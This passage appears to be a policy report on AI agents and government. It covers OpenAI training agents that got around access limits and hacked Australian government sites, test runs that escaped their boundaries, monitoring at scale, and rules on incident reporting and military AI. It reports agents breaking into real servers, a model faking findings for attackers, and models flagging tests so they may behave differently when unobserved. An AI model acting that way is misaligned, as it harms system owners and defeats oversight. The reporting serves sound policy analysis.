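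The records that Cable and colleagues collected fit this explanation. In November 2025, agents seem to have used the web security service only to look things up. By March 2026 they were finding ways around access limits, and by May and June they were trying to hack sites when other methods failed. The researchers say this is consistent with learning over one or more training runs but doesn't prove it, and they are less sure that the November activity came from the same agents. The change could also have come from OpenAI switching to more capable models during those months.

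An agent also has to work out why it can't open a page. The server may be busy, the address may have changed, or the owner may not want visitors. Trying another route is sensible in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Someone looking up school statistics would normally give up at a login page, knowing that breaking in is a crime and that the figure isn't worth it. An agent that gains nothing by stopping may treat the login page as one more failed step. On 6 March, for example, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried three increasingly elaborate routes as each one failed. Developers can't simply train this persistence away, because it makes agents useful when a page really is broken.

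If developers trained agents only on stored copies of web pages, the agents could not reach government systems during training. Live internet access makes training more realistic, but it also lets agents reach real servers, including those run by governments. The risk grows when developers or testers remove safeguards, which they sometimes do to find out how much a model could do without them.

A post by OpenAI (2026) on outside tests describes two cases from July. The UK AI Security Institute gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network and let them use the internet to download tools, but didn't tell them which uses were allowed. It later identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the exercise, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In the other case, the testing company Irregular told models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up connected them. The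 exercise's invented target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real site.

Those agents had orders to hack something, so their cases explain less about the Medicare breach than about how easily testers can lose control of a test's boundaries. Even telling a model that a target is real may not prevent an attack. When the UK institute replayed one scenario with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks, according to the institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also mentioned being tested more often, so they might behave differently outside tests.

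Weak monitoring gave the problem time to grow. The UK institute detected unusual data transfers three days after its exercise began and contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only after its agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. That hack led OpenAI to review "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

At that scale, people can't review every run. If one run in ten million did something it shouldn't, a billion runs would include 100 such cases, and a filter that wrongly flagged one harmless run in 10,000 would hide them among 100,000 false alarms. A narrower rule, such as pausing any run that sends a government address anything other than an ordinary page request, would be easier to enforce but would still miss agents that reach a site indirectly.

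### Attackers who use agents on purpose

On 24 November 2026, the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek. Neither warning shows how many government systems were breached, because critical infrastructure includes many systems that governments don't run, and a campaign can target an organisation without getting in.

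In an earlier confirmed case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic said the group got into a few of them, including government agencies, which it didn't name. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The agent also made things up, such as claiming that public information it had found was secret. Attackers therefore lose time to fabrication too, because someone has to check what the agent claims to have stolen.

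An agency that detects such an attack may not know at first whether a spy, a criminal or an AI company's training run is behind it. It has to respond in much the same way in all three cases, by closing the security hole and finding out what the intruder reached. Unlike a spy, an AI company can then hand over records of what its agent did.

### Were the flaws there all along?

The NCSC said the recent attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, similarly told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the June breaches were "not super sophisticated" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

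The Australian cases support them. Somebody had left a key exposed in Victoria and login details inside a public map in New South Wales, and the Medicare portal would have accepted instructions from a human stranger too. Removing exposed keys, repairing known flaws and limiting what a public server can do would have stopped these agents just as they would stop a person. Kwon's company has an interest in stressing how simple the breaches were, but the NCSC doesn't.

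AI still made a difference, because few people would have bothered to break in for the price of skin cream. Suppose testing one website for flaws costs $500 if a person does it and $5 if an agent does. With $5,000, the person can test ten sites and the agent 1,000. If one site in 50 has a usable flaw, the person will probably find none, while the agent will find about 20 on average. These prices are invented, but they show why an obscure site can no longer rely on attackers ignoring it.

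Agencies therefore have reason to review old statistics servers and other systems that they have left alone because nothing valuable was on them. They could also make public data easier to download. Agents sent the Education Department more than 200,000 requests for figures that it already publishes, and offering those figures in a single file would have removed much of the reason to probe the site. Easier downloads wouldn't deter a spy or help with data that an agency has good reason to withhold.

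The NCSC's reassurance also applies only to the attacks it has seen, many of which used cheap models, so it is weaker evidence about what the strongest models could do to a well-defended network. Blocking "nearly all" attacks may also still leave many breaches if the number of attacks keeps rising. An agency that blocks 99 per cent of attempts will suffer ten times as many breaches if attempts increase tenfold, unless its defences improve.

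### What OpenAI has promised

Kwon apologised to the inquiry on 6 October and said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The company now promises to notify affected organisations immediately and keep them updated. It is reviewing its agents' test runs back to November 2025 and has added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet improperly. It says it would support a legal duty to report such incidents.

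OpenAI promised Australia a taskforce of local experts from outside the company. Before the end of 2026, they are due to propose better rules for reporting incidents and protecting government systems. Australian governments and businesses will also get credits from OpenAI's $1 billion fund for cyber defence.

OpenAI's record gives reason for caution about these promises. On 4 August, in its post about the outside tests, it said it would establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes" in the coming weeks. By 12 August it had recorded the Medicare breach, but it then waited 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. The August promise concerned tests by outside partners, not OpenAI's own training, but the delay suggests that the company hadn't applied the lesson more widely. By contrast, OpenAI had published an account of the UK institute's incident one day after hearing of it.

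Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic can report only what it finds, so the value of that assurance depends on how thoroughly it has searched its records.

Immediate notice also has risks, because early reports will sometimes be wrong and an agency that receives many of them may start to ignore them. A short first message could reduce this problem by naming the affected server, the flaw and someone to call, with the full account to follow. Services Australia could have started repairs with that information alone.

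### Australia's review and the law it plans

The Albanese government commissioned a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review with help from agencies including the Signals Directorate and Services Australia, so the government was partly examining itself. The government at first released only the recommendations, but PM&C's full report, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, is now public. It covers the government's own incident handling and cyber security as well as the duties of AI companies.

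Australia's review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). It created no new duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. News reports made the response sound more settled. For example, Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, writes that Australia will require AI companies to report hacks. The government plans to create a safety regulator and to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

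The review also asks for options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Hacking laws generally require that a person meant to gain access without permission, which is hard to show when a company gave its agent a harmless question. The new offence could make the company liable for not taking reasonable steps to stop the agent. Lawmakers would have to define "reasonable steps", and a vague standard could discourage companies from searching their old records for incidents that might incriminate them.

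A reporting deadline could create the same problem. If Australian law had given OpenAI 72 hours from the day it recorded the breach, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But the 72 hours would have started only after the 54 days in which OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach. A company that monitored its agents poorly would rarely have anything to report, so a deadline needs to come with a duty to monitor.

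In a letter to Albanese on 12 October, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. That condition would not cover models trained elsewhere, which can reach an Australian website just as easily. The committee also called for an immediate review of the protections on government data, which doesn't depend on any company's cooperation and would help against human attackers too.

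## Which safeguards do governments require, and are they enough?

Governments require mostly sensible safeguards for civilian AI, such as testing, monitoring and human review. But they rarely say how accurate a system must be, and they usually let agencies judge their own compliance. They also exempt many defence and intelligence systems, where mistakes can be fatal. On present evidence, a department that only follows the rules could still make most of the errors described so far.

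### What M-25-21 requires

The main American rule for civilian agencies is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Executive Office of the President that is usually known by its number, M-25-21. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees it. The memorandum's strictest requirements apply only to high-impact AI.

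An agency can't avoid the high-impact label by having an official approve each result, because the label applies with or without human oversight. But the label covers only AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision. If a caseworker reads an AI summary and then the full file, the agency can argue that the decision was based on the file. Veterans Affairs reasoned similarly when it left its clinical chat tools unlabelled.

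High-impact uses have to meet seven minimum practices:

| Practice | What the agency must do | What the memorandum leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for real-world results, by querying the service if the supplier won't share the model | How accurate the system has to be |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and likely effects on rights, and have an official sign for the risk | The independent reviewer works for the same agency |
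| Monitoring | Look for harm, changes to the system and changes in its data | How often, and what is "feasible" |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the system | Whether they can catch its errors |
| Human oversight | Make people accountable and provide a fail-safe | The fail-safe is required only "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal | Whether people learn that AI was involved |
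| Feedback | Let users and the public comment | When this is "appropriate" |

The monitoring practice covers both silent updates and stale data, so an agency that followed it properly would need something like a regression test. The accuracy standard is the weak point. Agencies must plan to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't perform "at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what that level is. OMB had a reason not to set a single figure, since none would suit both a cancer scan and a document search. But it could have required each agency to publish its own figure before testing, so that none could choose a standard its system had already met.

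An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it each year and publish a summary. The same officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which is an awkward combination. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the officer certifies them, although agencies should still apply the practices where they can.

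M-25-21 also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover an American copy of Robodebt, which used a fixed averaging rule.

### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the seven practices for each high-impact use or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports the results of asking 28 agencies what they had done:

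- **Veterans Affairs** filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them.
- **The Labor Department** said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. Its new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from documents.
- **NASA** said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review and that monitoring was still in development.
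- **The State Department** gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.
- **The Energy Department** removed the label from both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory.
- **Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce** had neither replied nor posted updated inventories.

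Homeland Security's silence matters most because its high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. The department was operating during a partial government shutdown at the time, but it had known about the deadline for a year.

The Department of Energy may have been right to remove the high-impact label, since an office assistant at a laboratory seldom decides anyone's rights. The department also has one of the few waivers that FedScoop found, for a document search tool at Los Alamos that it doesn't classify as high-impact. A tool without the label doesn't need a waiver, so either someone was being careful or the department was unsure of its classification. Having few waivers doesn't necessarily mean that an agency complies well, because it can also avoid the work that a waiver would excuse by removing the label.

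Some agencies struggle even to list their AI. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, although Congress had made annual inventories mandatory in 2022, according to a GAO report covered by FedScoop.

Nearly all this evidence comes from agencies reporting on themselves. A completed "pre-deployment testing" field shows that someone reported doing a test, but not what the test found. The inspector general's review at Veterans Affairs was more informative because inspectors looked at the prompts staff were using and found clinical uses that were missing from the inventory.

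### The systems M-25-21 leaves out

M-25-21 doesn't apply to AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. Intelligence agencies are entirely exempt from its rules for high-impact AI.

A separate order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), governs much of this work. President Trump issued it on 5 June 2026 to replace a Biden-era memorandum. CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* lists the order's four pillars as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the order mentions constitutional rights and privacy but gives agencies little guidance on how to protect them.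 Another order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, requires these systems to be at least as secure against cyberattack as other federal systems, which protects the data but doesn't make the answers more accurate.

NSPM-11 is stricter than the civilian rules in one respect. Agencies must ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that the armed forces depend on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). If agencies enforce this, it rules out unannounced updates. It could also delay urgent repairs, and a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would need permission to switch off its own model.

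The main rule for weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, or by early September. The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires rigorous testing and a design that lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

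Nobody has defined "appropriate levels". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. That is a reasonable defence for weapons as different as a missile interceptor and an armed drone, but the vagueness also makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

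Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 would probably not have helped at Minab. It excludes systems that aren't weapons, and Maven is planning software. The directive addresses who or what chooses the target, but a person appears to have approved this one, and the school was hit because of an old record that a human could approve as easily as a machine. Just Security similarly suggests that rules focused on the weapon may miss AI used earlier in the process.

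The directive is also only Pentagon policy. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that under Hegseth's AI strategy, a Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive "any non-statutory requirement" that slows the delivery of AI. On its face, that power covers the directive. In June a Senate committee approved a draft that would write the human judgment requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passes it, the board couldn't waive the requirement.

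### Europe, Britain and Australia

The European Union's AI Act will impose the most detailed duties on public bodies, but not soon. Its high-risk category includes many systems used in welfare, policing, migration and the courts. Before first using one, a public body will have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. It will also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months and, with some exceptions for police work, tell people when AI helps make a decision about them. The people overseeing the system will have to be able to stop it and know about automation bias.

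These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless someone substantially modifies it. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unmodified, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A welfare office that buys a system in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before the duties apply. It isn't obvious whether replacing the language model inside a product would count as a substantial modification.

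The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force used the same system against ordinary crime, the Act would apply to that use.

Britain has no equivalent law and relies more on guidance. The government's *AI Playbook* tells departments to keep "meaningful human control" at the right stages, and central departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. British data protection law lets people contest significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The Home Office can treat its AI summaries as outside that protection because a caseworker decides each asylum claim, even if the caseworker did not check the summary.

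Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* requires agencies to name accountable officials and publish statements about how they use AI. It excludes the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies, whereas the US memo M-25-21 covers the Pentagon's AI outside national security systems. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes draft targeting procedures for units to use because formal doctrine does not yet provide any.

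### Who has to report a failure?

Most reporting duties cover stolen data or disasters, and few would apply to a wrong decision about one person. The table shows some of the main deadlines:

| Who must report | What they must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Cyber security incidents | CISA | One hour after the agency's security team identifies it |
| Public bodies in the EU and UK | Personal data breaches that put people at risk | The data protection regulator | 72 hours |
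| Suppliers of high-risk AI in the EU, once the rules apply | Serious incidents | The national market regulator | 15 days, or 10 after a death |
| Large AI developers in California | Critical safety incidents | The state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Large AI developers in New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | The state | 72 hours |

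*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the 15-day and 72-hour limits for developers. New York's limit is much shorter, but both states' laws mainly address catastrophes, such as deaths caused by a developer losing control of a model. The Medicare breach, which exposed program files and hurt nobody, might not have qualified under either law. Australia's planned reporting law may cover such breaches at its own agencies.

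M-25-21 gives agencies 30 days to tell OMB about a waiver, but none of its seven practices sets a deadline for reporting a wrong decision. If an agency's AI wrongly stops 500 people's benefits without exposing their data, no deadline in the table applies to the agency. The officials who discover the error are often those who bought or approved the system, and they may learn of it only through appeals. Inspectors general, auditors and courts can intervene, but usually only after someone reports the error to them.

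In military cases, the command under investigation may also receive the findings, as Central Command did after Minab, and so influence what the public learns.

A better rule would require the agency to report to its inspector general or another body that doesn't run the programme, and to tell the people affected. It would need a threshold, such as any error that changed a decision for ten or more people, because reporting every mistake would produce more reports than anyone could read. The agency should also have to report any error that led to a death or wrongful detention.

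### Who sets the limits on military AI?

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about whether a supplier may limit the government's lawful uses of its model. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

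The limit on weapons was about reliability. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that such weapons might one day prove vital, but that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the department hadn't accepted the company's offer to work together on improving reliability. The limit on surveillance was about the law, which lets the government buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI can now combine these harmless-looking records into a picture of anyone's life, which is the mosaic effect on a national scale.

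The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose. The democratic case for this is strong. Voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but neither chose Anthropic's management. A commander also can't rely on a tool that might refuse an order because its maker reads the contract differently. The Pentagon can add that Directive 3000.09 already requires testing and human judgment, so some limits would remain without the supplier's.

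Hegseth declared Anthropic's products a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered their removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts, which have reached different results under different laws:

- **California, August 2026:** A federal judge ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".
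- **Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026:** A federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered permitted, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

The Pentagon can therefore continue to exclude Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

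Both sides have used the unreliability of AI to support their case. Anthropic gave it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested it was also a reason for the Pentagon to distrust Claude, and one called the technology "a fundamental black box". But every large language model is unpredictable in this sense, including those that replaced Claude. Unpredictability is a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular only when combined with the fear that the company would interfere.

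Neither court had to decide whether a language model is reliable enough to choose targets. A supplier's contract is a poor way to settle that question, because its limits stop applying when the customer finds another supplier, as the Pentagon did. A Pentagon directive isn't much more durable, since the department can rewrite it. A law would bind both the department and its suppliers, so the Senate draft matters more for safety than the outcome of the lawsuit, although the draft's wording is as vague as the directive's.

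### Two checks and one old record

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI agent to find claimants who earn too much to qualify. The agent reads in an earnings database that a claimant has a full-time job and proposes to stop her payments. She lost the job in March, but her employer never updated the record. A second program checks the proposal against the same database and passes it. A caseworker then opens the database, sees the job and approves the proposal.

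Suppose that each check misses 10 per cent of the agent's errors. If their misses are independent, 1 per cent of errors (0.10 × 0.10) would get past both, or ten of every 1,000 wrong proposals. But the two checks share a source and therefore its mistakes, so their misses are not independent.

Let c be the share of the agent's errors that come from the old database, and assume that both checks always miss these. To miss 10 per cent overall, each check must miss a share m of the other errors, where c + (1 − c)m = 0.10. If those other misses are independent, both checks miss c + (1 − c)m² of all errors. The table shows how many of 1,000 wrong proposals get through, and what happens when the agency adds a third check that also misses 10 per cent:

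| Share of errors caused by the database | Two checks | Third check uses the same database | Third check uses another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2% | 27 | 21 | 3 |
| 5% | 53 | 50 | 5 |
| 9% | 90 | 90 | 9 |

In the last row, two checks are hardly better than one, and a third that uses the same database adds nothing. Under M-25-21, the agency would still get credit for testing, monitoring and human oversight, because the seven practices don't require them to use different sources.

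The claimant is the cheapest independent source here. Before stopping her payments, the agency could write to her with the employer and earnings it has on record and ask whether they are right. Some people won't reply, perhaps because they are ill or have moved, so the agency shouldn't treat silence as agreement. It could telephone them or ask the employer instead. Robodebt also contacted people, but it left them to disprove a debt.

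An agency can measure how often two checks miss the same errors by putting 100 wrong records into a test copy of the database and counting how many get past both. If the checks were independent and each missed 10 per cent, about one record would get past both. Five or more would do so by chance only about once in 300 tests, so that result would point to a shared weakness. The errors have to be in the records, because if the agency planted only wrong calculations, both checks might catch them and look much safer than they are.

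### Stopping the system and working without it

The power to stop an AI system is of little use if the department can't work without the system. At the speeds caseworkers recorded in the Home Office's pilot, a department with 10,000 asylum interviews a month would need about 80 full-time caseworkers without the AI summary tool and 54 with it. If it cut its staff to 54 and then had to switch the tool off, it would fall behind by about 3,200 interviews a month. Managers would be tempted to keep a faulty system running to avoid that backlog.

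A department therefore needs a fallback it has tested. It could switch the AI off for one day every few months, count how many cases staff complete by hand, and decide in advance which cases staff would handle first. A second supplier's model is a quicker fallback when the first model fails or, as with Claude, when the government bans it. A second model won't help when the fault is in a database that both models use.

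The department should give one named person the power to stop the system, and a deputy who can do so at night. That person shouldn't be responsible for meeting the programme's targets, which probably rules out an officer whose job is to promote AI. The triggers for stopping the system should be written down, such as a failed regression test or ten upheld appeals with the same cause, so that it's easier to act before the evidence is complete. Someone else should have to approve the restart.

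Shutting down a system also has to leave people safe. If the benefits agent goes down, payments should continue until a person has looked at each case. A hospital or a military unit may have no safe way to shut down a system, since losing it during an emergency can kill people. Operators there should instead be able to block one kind of output, such as strike plans based on lapsed records, while the rest of the system keeps working.

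Once the system has stopped, staff must find the decisions it has already affected. For each case, the department would need to record the model version, the documents the model used and their dates, the model's answer, any changes the official made, and who approved the result. Veterans Affairs kept no such record for notes written with its chat tools. The EU's six-month minimum for logs is too short, since the authorities took years to accept that some of the Dutch parents had done nothing wrong. It would be better to keep these records for as long as someone can appeal, though the department would have to restrict access because they would contain much private information.

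### Uses to rule out

For some decisions, no combination of checks is enough. The EU has banned a few uses of AI since February 2025, including social scoring and using purely a person's personality or profile to predict that they will commit a crime. Services Australia has ruled out using AI to process claims. The United States, Britain, France and China have promised that people will make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

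A ban makes most sense when the harm is irreversible, nobody can check the answer against an independent source, and there is no time for a second opinion. Launching nuclear weapons on a model's recommendation meets all three conditions. Letting an assistant search the addresses of protected witnesses meets the first, and the benefit is so small that a department can keep those files out of its reach. Stopping someone's only income without any human contact is a closer case, because the agency can repay the money. But the agency also has time to ask the person first, so it has little excuse not to.

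Bans can also block useful systems. Amodei accepts that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, and a blanket ban on AI in welfare would prohibit tools that find people who are owed money. A government can limit this harm by banning the use of AI for a particular decision instead of banning a whole technology, and by reviewing the ban on a fixed date. The review should use error rates for that decision, measured by someone other than the supplier or the department that wants to buy the system.
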